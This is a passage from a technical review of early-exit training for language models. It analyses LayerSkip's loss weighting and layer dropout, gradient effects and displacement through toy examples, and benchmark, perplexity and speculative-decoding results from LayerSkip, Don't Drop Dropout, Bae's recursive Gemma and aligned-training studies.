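| Llama 2 13B, further pretraining | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rotational, $R=39$ |
| Llama 2 1.5B, from scratch | 24 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Rotational, $R=23$ |
| Llama 2 7B, from scratch | 32 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Rotational, $R=31$ |
| Llama 1 7B, tuning on code | 32 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Rotational, $R=16$ |
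| Llama 1.5B, tuning on one task | 24 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Gradual |

The definition of the rotational curriculum does not specify whether the last layer takes turns with the others or is always active. With $R = 8$ in the 32-layer example, four exits are active at a time. If the last layer took turns, it would be active in one step out of eight and have 59 per cent of the loss in that step, or about 7 per cent on average over all steps. If it were always active, it would have between 42 and 59 per cent of the loss at each step, and about 51 per cent on average.

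The settings make it more likely that the last layer was always active. In three of the runs, $R$ is one less than the number of layers, which equals the number of early exits. A developer would choose this value to cycle through the early exits one at a time while keeping the last layer active. If the last layer had taken turns with the early exits in the 7B model trained from scratch, 30 of every 31 steps would have trained a single early exit and left out the loss on the final prediction. It seems unlikely that such a model could keep a final accuracy close to an ordinary model's, as this one did. If the last layer was always active in that run, its average share was about 82 per cent.

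Released code also supports this, though only code from outside the LayerSkip team. A LayerSkip-style trainer by the Hugging Face user ariG23498 rotates through the early layers one at a time and adds the last layer's loss at every step. It simplifies the method by giving the two losses equal weight and passing intermediate states to the output matrix without the final normalisation. This code is evidence of how another programmer understood the method, and the original runs may have differed.

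The aligned training of Jiang and colleagues also uses a shared head but has a simpler weighting. The exit after $l$ layers has the weight

$$\lambda_l = \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}$$

The weights add up to 1 and rise in a straight line. In a 32-layer model, the last layer has only 6 per cent of the loss, and the first 16 exits together have 26 per cent. The following table compares the average shares in such a model, with $e_{scale} = 0.2$ for LayerSkip:

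| Weighting | Exits 1–16 | Exits 17–31 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50.0% | 46.9% | 3.1% |
| Aligned training | 25.8% | 68.2% | 6.1% |
| LayerSkip, all exits active | 12.2% | 76.7% | 11.1% |
| LayerSkip, $R=8$, last layer takes turns | 11.6% | 81.0% | 7.4% |
| LayerSkip, $R=8$, last layer always active | 6.9% | 42.5% | 50.6% |

Two models described as trained with exit losses can therefore have been trained very differently. The final prediction may account for half of the loss in one model and a sixteenth in the other.

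### The gradient that each layer receives

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Write $\ell_k$ for the loss on the prediction after $k$ layers, and $\theta_l$ for the weights of the layer that produces $x_l$. In an ordinary model, the gradient for those weights comes from the last loss alone. With exits, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta_l} = \sum_{k=l}^{L} w_k\,\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \theta_l}$$

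The sum starts at $l$ because predictions made before layer $l$ runs can't depend on it. The first layer therefore receives gradients from every exit, and the last layer from only one. Elbayad and colleagues rescaled each block's gradients to address this imbalance.

The solution that Chen and colleagues found for split models also shows how the signals combine. Suppose that each processor holds a group of consecutive layers and passes the state $x_i$ on to the next. On the way back, it receives a vector $g_i$ from the next processor, which gives the gradient of all the later losses with respect to $x_i$. It then trains its own layers on

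$$\mathcal L_i^{aux} = \mathcal L_i + \langle g_i, x_i\rangle$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is its own weighted exit loss and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. It treats $g_i$ as a constant. They prove by induction that this gives every weight the right gradient. The last processor has only its own loss, so its gradient is correct. If one processor's gradient is correct, the vector that it sends back is correct too, and the chain rule then gives the right gradient on the processor before it.

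The state at an exit therefore receives two gradients, one from the exit's own loss and one, $g_i$, from everything that comes later. The exit loss helps the later layers when the two gradients point in similar directions, but when they oppose each other, training has to compromise between them.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the gradient of the final loss reaches every layer directly. Ordinary training therefore already favours layers that add the right answer in a form the output head can decode. But this signal weakens once later layers supply the answer.

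Exit losses should change the layers because they can produce a much larger gradient than the final loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. Suppose the last layer gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, while the head applied after layer 12 gives it 0.10. The gradient from the final loss then has a magnitude of only 0.01, while the gradient from an exit loss at layer 12 would have a magnitude of 0.90.

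With the LayerSkip weights and every exit active, the exit after 12 layers has 1.2 per cent of the total weight, and the last layer has 11.1 per cent. But the early exit's push is 0.90 × 0.012, or about 0.011, which is roughly ten times the last layer's push of 0.01 × 0.111, or about 0.001. This calculation leaves out the normalisation step and the indirect routes through later layers, so it isn't a measurement of any real model. It shows why we can't judge how strongly each loss affects the layers from the shares in the table.

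### An answer in the wrong direction

A very small example shows how the choice of head matters. Take a network with two layers that must answer $y$, which is either +1 or −1. Its state has two entries, and the output head reads only the first one as its score. Layer 1 works out the answer but writes it in the second entry. Layer 2 copies it into the first entry at four times the size:

$$x_1 = (0,\; y), \qquad x_2 = (4y,\; y)$$

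The final prediction is right with 98 per cent probability. After layer 1, the output head reads 0 and gives each answer a probability of one half, even though the state contains everything needed to answer perfectly.

Suppose that layer 1 can learn to write $(ay, y)$, with $a$ starting at 0, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The final loss pushes $a$ up with a gradient of magnitude only 0.018, because the final answer is already almost certain. An exit loss read through the shared head pushes $a$ up with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, so layer 1 soon writes its answer where the output head can read it. The network had already computed the answer at layer 1, and the exit loss only changed the direction of the vector that layer 1 writes.

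If the shared head is also trainable, the exit loss changes it too. In this example, the loss initially pushes the head to read the second entry exactly as strongly as it pushes layer 1 to write to the first. A real shared head is less free to adapt to one layer because it must also read the states from all the others.

A private head needs no change in the layer, because it can learn to read the second entry and be right every time, even if the backbone is frozen. If the backbone is trained too, the exit loss may just make layer 1 write a larger number in the second entry. Someone who later applied the logit lens would still find no answer at layer 1, although the model's own exit there worked perfectly.

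### An answer that needs another layer

In other cases, no such change of direction is enough. Suppose a network must compute whether two bits, $A$ and $B$, differ (their exclusive-or), and all four combinations are equally common. $B$ is at the current position in the text and $A$ is at an earlier one. For simplicity, suppose layer 1 only fetches $A$ and layer 2 only compares the two bits.

After layer 1, the state holds both bits, but a linear head can't read the answer from them. Any linear score has the form $s(A,B) = aA + bB + c$, so

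$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

A correct score would have to be negative for both pairs on the left and positive for both on the right, which is impossible. The lowest loss any such head can reach, shared or private, is 0.693, which it gets by giving each answer a probability of one half. A private head with its own feed-forward block could solve the problem, but it would then be doing layer 2's computation.

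We now add a hint $C$ at another earlier position, which agrees with the right answer 70 per cent of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the bits. Layer 1 can fetch only one item. If it fetches $A$, the exit's loss stays at 0.693, but layer 2 can answer perfectly and the final loss is close to 0. If it fetches $C$, both the exit and the last layer can predict the answer with 70 per cent confidence, for a loss of 0.611 each.

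Ordinary training has every reason to fetch $A$. With an exit loss, the best choice depends on the weights. Let the final loss have a weight of $w$ and the exit loss a weight of $1-w$. Fetching $A$ gives a total of $0.693(1-w)$, and fetching $C$ gives 0.611 whatever the weights are. The hint is therefore better whenever $w$ is below about 0.12. The network would then have a slightly better guess at layer 1 and a much worse final answer. (That this threshold lies close to LayerSkip's 11 per cent is a coincidence, since a different hint would move it.)

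The conflict exists only because layer 1 can't fetch both items. With more room, it could fetch $A$ for layer 2 and $C$ for the exit. If the exit used the shared head, the guess based on $C$ would remain in the running state, but layer 2 could outweigh it with a larger correction. A real transformer layer has many attention heads and a state with thousands of entries. It is hard to predict from first principles how often exit losses make such a layer run out of room.

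A single real layer has both attention and feed-forward blocks, so it could in principle fetch $A$ and compare it with $B$, even if ordinary training had spread this work over two layers or placed it near the end of the network. Doing the whole computation earlier would then lower an exit loss much more than the weak hint would.

### Three effects to look for

The examples suggest three ways an exit loss could change a transformer. Answers could become readable earlier, because the layers write what they had already computed in a form the output head can use. The early layers could start computing answers that ordinary training would have left to later layers. Early guesses could also displace information that the later layers need.

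A trained probe on a matched ordinary model can help tell these effects apart. If the exit loss only made answers more readable, a probe at layer 12 of the ordinary model should do about as well as the exit-trained model's exit at that layer. If the exit loss moved the computation earlier, no simple probe at that layer of the ordinary model should match the exit. Displacement should show up as a worse final answer or as later layers losing an ability.

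These effects can occur together. Moving one computation to layer 12 may push another out of it, and the exit loss may improve predictions of common words while harming a rarer skill. We therefore can't tell which effects occurred from a change in average accuracy at one layer.

### Why early exits might harm later layers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for displacement in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, which introduced the image network MSDNet. They added one intermediate classifier to a ResNet, an earlier kind of image network, and trained both classifiers together. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7 per cent, and it fell most when the intermediate classifier was near the start of the network.

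The MSDNet paper proposed that an early classifier shapes the early features for its own use and destroys information that later layers need. The paper compared a ResNet with a DenseNet, in which each layer directly receives the outputs of earlier layers. The extra classifier did far less harm in the DenseNet, presumably because later layers could bypass the features that served the early exit. MSDNet therefore uses dense connections.

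The experiment is relevant to transformers because a ResNet also adds each layer's output to a running state. Evidently, addition alone doesn't prevent interference. But a ResNet shrinks its image grid at several points, so the early state can't pass through unchanged, while a transformer's state stays the same size throughout. MSDNet also changes the architecture for a reason that doesn't apply to transformers. Features in the early layers of a convolutional network depend only on small patches of an image, which makes it hard to classify the whole image from them, while even the first layer of a transformer can attend to distant positions.

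The information loss was also a conjecture, which Huang and colleagues inferred from the fall in accuracy. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) examined it more directly in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*. They divided image networks into modules and trained each on its own classification loss. To save memory, they passed no gradients between modules. The early modules separated the classes better than the same layers of a normally trained network, but the complete network performed worse, and its performance fell further as the number of modules increased.

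Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each module's output retained about the image and about its class. The early modules had discarded information that their own classifiers didn't need but that later modules could have used. Later modules can't recover that information, however they are trained. Their remedy, InfoPro, changes the local loss to also favor keeping information about the module's input. One part of the new loss trains a small decoder to reconstruct the image from the module's output.

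This argument is much weaker for exit losses in transformers. Wang and colleagues' experiment corresponds to setting $g_i$ to zero in Chen and colleagues' equation, so an early module receives no signal when it discards useful information. In joint or mixed training, discarding that information raises the later losses, and $g_i$ pushes the early layers to keep it. Harm is not inevitable, but an exit loss can still cause it if its own push is stronger than that of $g_i$.

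Every later exit contributes to this protection, not only the last one, and its strength depends partly on the loss weights. With LayerSkip's weights, the exits after layer 16 always account for at least 85 per cent of the loss, so information that helps any of them has some protection. With equal weights, they account for only half. However, early exits usually make worse predictions, and as the layer 12 example showed, a bad prediction can produce a large gradient even with a small weight. Mixed training also protects this information, because the backbone has already learned what its later layers need before the exit losses begin to act on it.

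### What layer dropout should add

Layer dropout can change early predictions without any exit loss. When LayerSkip skips the last of 32 layers for a sample, the output head receives the state after layer 31, so the ordinary final loss for that sample is the same as an exit loss at layer 31. With $p_{max} = 0.1$, this happens 10 per cent of the time.

The effect fades very quickly at lower layers, because an exit requires skipping every layer above it at once. Training skips the last two layers together about 1 per cent of the time, the last three less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and all of the last 16 with a probability of less than one in a billion billion. At these layer dropout rates, only the exit loss trains the head to read states from the middle of the network.

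Dropout should affect the lower layers by making the network less dependent on any single later layer. If layer 25 is sometimes skipped, layer 26 must then work with the state from layer 24, and it can't rely on a result that only layer 25 can supply. Training therefore favours networks that spread important work over several layers or do it lower down, where skipping is rare. It also favours states that keep a similar form from one layer to the next, so that a layer can use them whether or not the previous layer ran. This would make a middle state easier for the output head to read, but only indirectly.

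Layer dropout also differs from an exit loss in how it treats information for later use. An exit loss at layer 12 scores the state there as a finished answer. Layer dropout leaves most of the later layers running, so the state at layer 12 can remain a poor answer as long as the layers that run can complete the computation. Layer dropout should therefore cause less of the displacement shown in the exclusive-or example. But a computation that strictly needs a chain of late layers becomes less reliable, since dropping any one of those layers can break it.

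The pattern of skipping affects which layers the network learns to work without. Elhoushi and colleagues note that an earlier method, LayerDrop, applied dropout to every other layer, which prepared the model for the removal of layers throughout its depth. Their schedule concentrates skipping near the top, where an early exit removes layers. The *prepare_layer_dropout* function in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, offers both patterns and by default turns skipping off during evaluation.

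Developers of large language models had mostly stopped using layer dropout because of reports that it lowered accuracy. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) challenges this with more than 2,400 training experiments. With suitable settings, a 3.9-billion-parameter model reached a lower validation loss with 20 per cent less training computation. The study also reports that models trained with layer dropout are better suited to early exit afterwards. An improvement in a LayerSkip model could therefore come from the dropout, the exit loss or both, and separating their effects requires models trained with each one alone.

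## Language models trained with and without LayerSkip

The main comparisons of language models with and without exit losses come from LayerSkip itself. Elhoushi and colleagues applied their recipe at several stages of training, and the quality of the comparison differs from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | Model | Training with LayerSkip | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 52 billion further tokens | Original model, no further tokens |
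| Continual pretraining | Llama 3 8B | 419 billion further tokens | Original model, no further tokens |
| From scratch | Llama 2 1.5B and 7B | 26 billion tokens | Same tokens, lower learning rate |
| Tuning on code | Llama 1 7B | 5.2 billion tokens | Same tokens and learning rate |
| Tuning on one task | Llama 1.5B | TOPv2 | Same data and learning rate |

TOPv2 is a dataset of requests that the model must turn into structured commands. The researchers also continued pretraining a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B.

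LayerSkip's training recipe has two parts, layer dropout and an exit loss, so the paper trains some models with only one of them and some with both. It plots curves for these variants, both for models trained from scratch and for models tuned on code. The continual-pretraining results and the scores in the tables are for both parts together.

### Middle and last layers after continual pretraining

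Each pair of numbers in the following table shows the original model first, then the model trained with LayerSkip. The middle layer is the exit halfway through the network, and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, middle | Wikipedia perplexity, last | MMLU, middle | MMLU, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 49.2 → 52.9 | 55.2 → 53.7 |
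| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 25.8 → 25.9 | 31.2 → 24.8 |

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. Applying the output head to the middle layer of the original Llama 3 8B gives a perplexity about that high. The middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B gives an even higher perplexity, which is possible only if the head assigns too much probability to wrong tokens.

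The very large improvements are therefore relative to a head that could hardly decode the middle state. We can't infer from them how much of the answer the state already contained, and Elhoushi and colleagues didn't apply a trained probe to the original models to measure this.

The upper half of the network also remains useful after LayerSkip training. In Llama 2 7B, it lowers the perplexity from 8.12 to 4.30.

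### Why multiple-choice answers survive an early exit

When the original Llama 2 13B exits at layer 20 of 40, its MMLU score drops by only six points. But it solves none of the HumanEval programming problems, and its score on NaturalQuestions, a test with open-ended answers, falls from 31.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two reasons. A multiple-choice question requires only one token from the model, while an open-ended answer requires many, and an early mistake can lead to more mistakes in the tokens that follow. The model also chooses from only two or four options on a multiple-choice question, rather than from a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

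The usual way of scoring such tests probably helps too. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of the listed options the head ranks highest, so a bias towards an irrelevant word doesn't affect it. Open-ended generation fails at the first word if the head ranks an irrelevant word highest. The original 13B model seems to have had such a bias. When it had to complete a sorting function from layer 24, it mostly repeated the word "welcome".

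Some of the accuracy that remains at the middle layer also comes from guessing. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, all four original models score 62.2 or 62.3 per cent at the middle layer, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". On MMLU, guessing gives 25 per cent. If we count only accuracy above 25 per cent, the middle layer keeps 66 per cent of the last layer's accuracy in Llama 2 7B and 80 per cent in Llama 2 13B, but only 6 per cent in Llama 3 8B. So not all ordinary models do well on multiple-choice questions at the middle layer.

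LayerSkip training makes open-ended generation from the middle layer possible, though still poor. In Llama 2 7B, it raises accuracy at layer 16 from 0.06 to 4.1 per cent on NaturalQuestions and from 0.6 to 11.8 per cent on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. At full depth, the same model scores 23.2 per cent on NaturalQuestions and 56.8 per cent on TriviaQA. When it exited at layer 20, the model wrote a plausible Python function for adding two lists, although the function needlessly sorted both lists first. Its passage about the capital of Egypt was fluent but repeatedly described the same pyramids in nearly the same words.

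### What the runs from scratch isolate

In the from-scratch experiments, the models with and without LayerSkip were trained on the same number of tokens. Each part of the recipe improved the early exits on its own. At the last layer, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks and rose on others.

These runs were short. The 7B model received fewer than four tokens per parameter, while *Don't Drop Dropout* uses 20 as the optimal number for a given computing budget. Some scores were so close to chance that Elhoushi and colleagues left those tests out. Small effects on the last layer could easily have gone unnoticed.

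The learning rates also differ. The 7B model's initial rate was 0.0008 with layer dropout and 0.0003 without it, and the 1.5B model's was 0.0008 with dropout and 0.0004 without it. Elhoushi and colleagues say they raised the rate when they used dropout, so the models trained with only an exit loss presumably kept the lower rate. If so, they provide the cleanest comparison in the paper, since only the loss changed.

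*Don't Drop Dropout*, a later paper whose lead author is also Elhoushi, suggests that this difference in learning rates was avoidable. It multiplies the output of each layer that runs by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the layer's chance of being skipped. This keeps the layer's average contribution the same at every dropout rate, and the best learning rate then hardly changed across small and medium dropout rates. The torchtune implementation of LayerSkip doesn't include this correction.

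Elhoushi and colleagues trained the 1.5B model from scratch on 32, 64 and 128 processors, or about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens, and measured perplexity on code at the middle layer (12) and the last layer (24). As expected, the last layer improved with more tokens, but in the ordinary model the middle layer's perplexity rose drastically. An exit loss prevented this rise, while layer dropout alone only reduced it.

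Ordinary training therefore moves the middle states away from a form that the output head can decode, even as the final predictions improve. Elhoushi and colleagues describe the states at different depths as close together early in training and far apart later. Consistent with this, *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* reports that the middle and last layers grow less similar across the Pythia checkpoints.

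As with the Pythia checkpoints, the middle layer may still have gained useful information that the output head can't decode. The experiment is also confounded because every run had 50,000 steps, so the runs with more tokens used larger batches instead of more updates. But the exit-loss variant shows that a 1.5B model can keep its middle layer readable without much harm to the last one, so the drift isn't necessary for good final predictions at that size.

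This result also helps make up for the weak control in the continual-pretraining experiments, where the original Llama 2 never received the extra 52 billion tokens. Ordinary training on those tokens would probably have left its middle layer no better, or made it worse, so the exit loss and dropout must account for most of the fall from 1,900 to 8.12.

Elhoushi and colleagues use the same trend to explain why Llama 3's middle layers start out so much worse than Llama 2's. By their count, Llama 3 was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. This explanation may be right, but Llama 3 also has a vocabulary four times as large, among other differences.

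### Early exits from layer dropout alone

LayerSkip used mild dropout, with a highest rate of 0.1 or 0.2. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, the researchers went much further and added no exit loss. They made skipping more common towards the top of the network and reduced it steadily to zero by the end of training. The following losses are for exits three-quarters of the way up and for the last layer:

| Model | Highest dropout rate | Loss at three-quarters depth | Loss at last layer |
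|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 0 | 3.943 | 1.849 |
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 2.329 | 1.836 |
| 3.9B | 0 | 3.834 | 1.732 |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 2.143 | 1.745 |

Training with LayerSkip lowers the 3.9B model's perplexity at three-quarters depth from 46 to 8.5. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens, the 3.9B model's final loss is slightly higher and the 1.8B model's is slightly lower.

These models had no explicit exit loss, but skipping every layer above an exit has the same effect as one. With dropout this strong, the chance of that is no longer negligible. At the start of training, the 3.9B model skips all ten of the top layers in its 40-layer stack about 3 per cent of the time, and this rate falls as training continues.

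The position of the skipped layers also matters. A schedule that dropped every other layer made models robust to losing layers throughout the network but didn't improve early exit.

In smaller models, the researchers also froze the backbone and trained an extra transformer layer at each exit to imitate the final prediction. Models pretrained with dropout still had lower losses at these exits. If dropout had only made the states easier for the output head to decode, the extra layer should have removed most of this advantage. The result suggests that dropout also changes what the early layers compute, but it doesn't show whether exit losses do too.

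### Agreement in drafts and collapse in free-running text

LayerSkip's other measure of the early layers is the acceptance rate in self-speculative decoding, which uses early exits without changing the model's output. The model drafts several tokens one at a time, exiting early for each. The remaining layers then check the whole draft in a single pass. Decoding keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and adds the full model's next token. The acceptance rate is the share of drafted tokens that are kept.

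The table below gives the rates for the continually pretrained models. CNN/DM and XSUM are news-summary tasks, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words the output shares with a reference text.

| Model | Task | Exit layer | Acceptance rate | ROUGE-2, exit alone | ROUGE-2, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/DM | 8 of 32 | 68.9% | 0.012 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2 7B | XSUM | 8 of 32 | 54.6% | 0.002 | 0.073 |
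| Llama 2 7B | HumanEval | 8 of 32 | 67.1% | 0.003 | 0.042 |
| Llama 2 13B | CNN/DM | 15 of 40 | 74.5% | 0.016 | 0.098 |
| Llama 2 13B | XSUM | 15 of 40 | 67.7% | 0.009 | 0.124 |

On CNN/DM, the full 7B model accepts more than two-thirds of the tokens drafted from layer 8, but text generated from layer 8 alone is almost useless. The original model scores 0.079 at full depth.

Individual drafted tokens agreed with the full model more than 68.9 per cent of the time. On this task, the model drafted 12 tokens at a time and kept 8.3 of them on average. It discards everything after the first mismatch, so each draft contains at most one token that the check rejected. Therefore, at least 8.3 out of every 9.3 tokens up to and including the mismatch, or 89 per cent, agreed with the full model.

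The reported speeds fit this reading. Drafting twelve tokens takes about 52 milliseconds, and a pass through the other 24 layers should take about 12 milliseconds. With nine tokens gained per round, the model would produce around 145 tokens per second, somewhat above the measured 128. If only 68.9 per cent of the draft tokens had agreed when compared individually, each round would have gained about three tokens, and the method would have been slower than ordinary generation.

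Text generated from an early exit alone can diverge from the full model's text even when the two agree on most tokens. If an exit has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the full model at each token, independently of the others, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing on 50 tokens in a row. In self-speculative decoding, the later layers correct the first mismatch before the next draft begins. Without that correction, the exit continues from its own mistake, and further mistakes become more likely as the text moves away from what the full model would have written.

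Short answers give less opportunity for this. On TOPv2, the full model accepted about 97 per cent of the tokens drafted from layer 12 of 24. Without checking, that exit got 79.4 per cent of the commands exactly right, compared with 82.9 per cent at full depth. The results at layer 6 are less certain because two tables give the same 76 per cent acceptance rate but different exact-match scores, 62.9 and 29.8 per cent.

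Agreement is also a poor measure of quality. On CNN/DM, the 7B model trained from scratch accepted 77.8 per cent of the tokens drafted from layer 8, a higher rate than that of the much better-trained Llama 2 7B. Training with exits from the start may have raised the rate, but a model with so little training may also write simpler text that is easier to predict.

Elhoushi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for an unmodified model exiting at the same layer, so their table can't show how much of the agreement comes from LayerSkip. Shan and colleagues' measurements of the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 7B allow a rough comparison. When that model wrote summaries, its top word first matched the final one at layer 21.11 of 32 on average. For the average to be that high, at most about 45 per cent of tokens can have matched by layer 8. The model and the texts were different, but the gap between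 45 and 89 per cent is large enough to suggest that LayerSkip greatly increased the agreement.

*Don't Drop Dropout* includes ordinary models, but its drafts come from a subset of layers chosen by search instead of an early exit. At three model sizes, from 270 million to 906 million parameters, models trained without dropout accepted 90 to 94 per cent of these drafts. The subsets took about two-thirds as long to run as the full model, so the speed-up at these sizes was at most 6 per cent. With a highest dropout rate of 0.4, held constant through training, acceptance was between 89 and 97 per cent and the subsets took less than half as long as the full model. The acceptance rates alone don't show most of the benefit of dropout, because the search can keep acceptance high by using more layers.

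An exit's margin, a measure of how clearly its top word leads, can also help predict when the exit will disagree with the final layer. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025), a study of how to serve many early-exit requests at once, compared the top words at the exit and the final layer as LayerSkip models processed text generated at full depth. For exits more than a quarter of the way up, it paired tokens where the exit agreed with tokens where it didn't. The agreeing token had the larger margin in 79 to 98 per cent of pairs in the 13B model, and in 87 to 97 per cent in a 70B model. A system that exits only when the margin is large should therefore avoid many of the mistakes that ruin text from a fixed exit.

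### What the last layer loses

Elhoushi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy at the last layer as minimal for Llama 2 and larger for Llama 3. *Don't Drop Dropout*, however, cites LayerSkip as reporting "non-negligible accuracy degradation".

The continual-pretraining results can support either description. MMLU fell at the last layer in all four models, by 1.5 to 6.4 points, and the smallest model ended at the level of guessing. Llama 3 8B also fell from 54.2 to 45.0 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. But perplexity on Wikipedia stayed the same or improved, and Llama 2 7B rose from 13.4 to 15.9 per cent on HumanEval. (HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that is a difference of four.)

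The missing control matters much more here than for the middle layers, because further pretraining on a different data mixture can harm a model even without an exit loss. In the doctoral thesis *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, Bae (2025) trained an ordinary Gemma model further on SlimPajama, an open text collection. Its scores on all the benchmark tasks gradually fell, probably because Google had pretrained it on better data. Some of Llama 3's six-point loss on MMLU could have the same cause. Elhoushi and colleagues instead suspect that a very unreadable middle layer is harder to repair without disturbing the last layer. Deciding between these explanations would require training Llama 3 on the same 419 billion tokens without LayerSkip.

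The fine-tuning experiments have better controls. On TOPv2, the ordinary model got 85.9 per cent of commands exactly right and the LayerSkip model got 82.9 per cent. With the layers after layer 12 removed, the ordinary model got none right, while the LayerSkip model got nearly 80 per cent. This run used strong settings, with the final prediction given about 12 per cent of the total loss weight in the second half of training, when every exit was active. When Llama 1 7B was fine-tuned on code, LayerSkip barely reduced performance at the last layer. Both experiments combined the exit loss with dropout, so they don't isolate the effect of the exit loss.

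Dropout by itself can slightly lower benchmark scores. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, the 1.8B model with dropout scored lower than the ordinary one on nine of eleven benchmark tasks and the same on the other two, even though its final loss was lower. Most of the differences in score were a percentage point or less.

Bae's experiments isolate the exit loss more directly, though in an unusual network. Bae converted Gemma into a recursive model, which passes its state through one block of nine layers twice instead of through 18 separate layers. After training this model on 15 billion tokens, Bae trained it on another 15 billion with an added loss on the prediction after the first pass. Some runs also used distillation, which taught the first pass to imitate the second. The scores are averages over seven benchmark tasks:

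| Weight of first-pass loss relative to final loss | Distillation | Accuracy after first pass | Accuracy after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 49.8% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | No | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 48.0% | 52.6% |

Before this stage, the final accuracy was 51.7 per cent. The larger exit weight lowered it by more than a point, and it rose slightly with the smaller one. The rise doesn't show that the exit loss helped, since the additional tokens alone might have raised accuracy further. But the runs differ only in their losses, so they can be compared fairly with each other. Raising the relative weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the accuracy of the final prediction by about two points and raised that of the first pass by two to three.

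When Bae added the exit loss during the first 15 billion tokens, while the model was still adapting to its recursive form, the final output got worse. Bae therefore trained the exit afterwards, with the small weight and distillation.

These numbers may not apply to an ordinary stack of layers. In the recursive model, the first-pass loss changes weights that the second pass also uses, so the two predictions conflict more directly than those from different exits of a normal transformer. In LayerSkip, the layers above an exit can still specialise.

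*Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of early-exit language models, also addresses this conflict. Its method trains the backbone and all exits together but reduces the weight of the exit losses over time. The exits are meant to speed up learning in the lower layers at first, then interfere less as the full model converges. LayerSkip's gradual curriculum works in the opposite direction, adding exits as training proceeds.

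## Where predictions settle after exit-loss training

Perplexities and acceptance rates show that exit losses improve early predictions, but they don't measure the layer at which a prediction settles. Jiang and colleagues measured this directly by comparing models given ordinary training with matched models given their aligned training, which adds an exit loss at every layer through one shared head. In an image classifier and in GPT-2, more predictions settled in the early layers after aligned training. Accuracy still rose with depth, so the later layers remained useful.

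### The matched pairs

The image experiments used DeiT-S, a 12-layer transformer. Jiang and colleagues trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also took a copy pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. For each model, they applied the output head after every layer and counted how many predictions had settled at that layer.

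The language experiments used BERT, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and the 12-layer GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The aligned BERT was more accurate than the ordinary one at every layer. The aligned GPT-2 predicted the next word better from its intermediate layers, and text generated from those layers was more varied and closer in topic to the prompt. Its predictions also settled earlier. The paper plots the GPT-2 counts but gives no average settling layer, so we can't say how many layers an early exit would save.

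GPT-2 trained for 40,000 steps, each on eight passages of 256 tokens, or about 82 million tokens in all. This is very little for a language model, so the exit losses seem more likely to have made existing answers readable than to have taught the early layers much new computation, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Jiang and colleagues trained the image models by alternating the aligned loss with the ordinary final loss, because earlier researchers had reported that the aligned loss lowered accuracy at the last layer. In a 12-layer model, the linear weights give the last layer 2/13 of the aligned loss, or 15 per cent, but its average share over both kinds of step is about 58 per cent. Replacing the linear weights with equal ones improved the early exits and made the last layer worse.

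A more direct way to try to make the layers alike is to add a term to the ordinary loss that rewards each state for pointing in the same direction as the last one. In experiments, this hardly raised the similarity or accuracy of the intermediate layers. The exit loss raised both, even though it contains no term for similarity.

### Effective depth

To summarise a whole model, Jiang and colleagues define its effective depth as the first layer that reaches a chosen accuracy:

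$$d^{\epsilon} = \min\{\, l : \text{Acc}^{(l)} \ge 1-\epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\text{Acc}^{(l)}$ is the accuracy when the output head is applied to layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ is the highest error rate we accept. If no layer is accurate enough, the effective depth equals the number of layers. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the effective depth was 12 for the ordinary 12-layer model and about 7 for the aligned one.

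Effective depth depends on whether answers are correct and settling on whether they match the last layer's, but the two nearly coincide when accuracy is very high. Suppose a model gets at least 99 per cent of pictures right at each layer from 7 to 12, the last. At most 1 per cent are wrong at each layer, so at most 6 per cent are wrong at one or more of the six. At least 94 per cent therefore have the right label at all six layers and have settled by layer 7. This reasoning doesn't apply to next-word prediction, where no layer's accuracy is close to 99 per cent.

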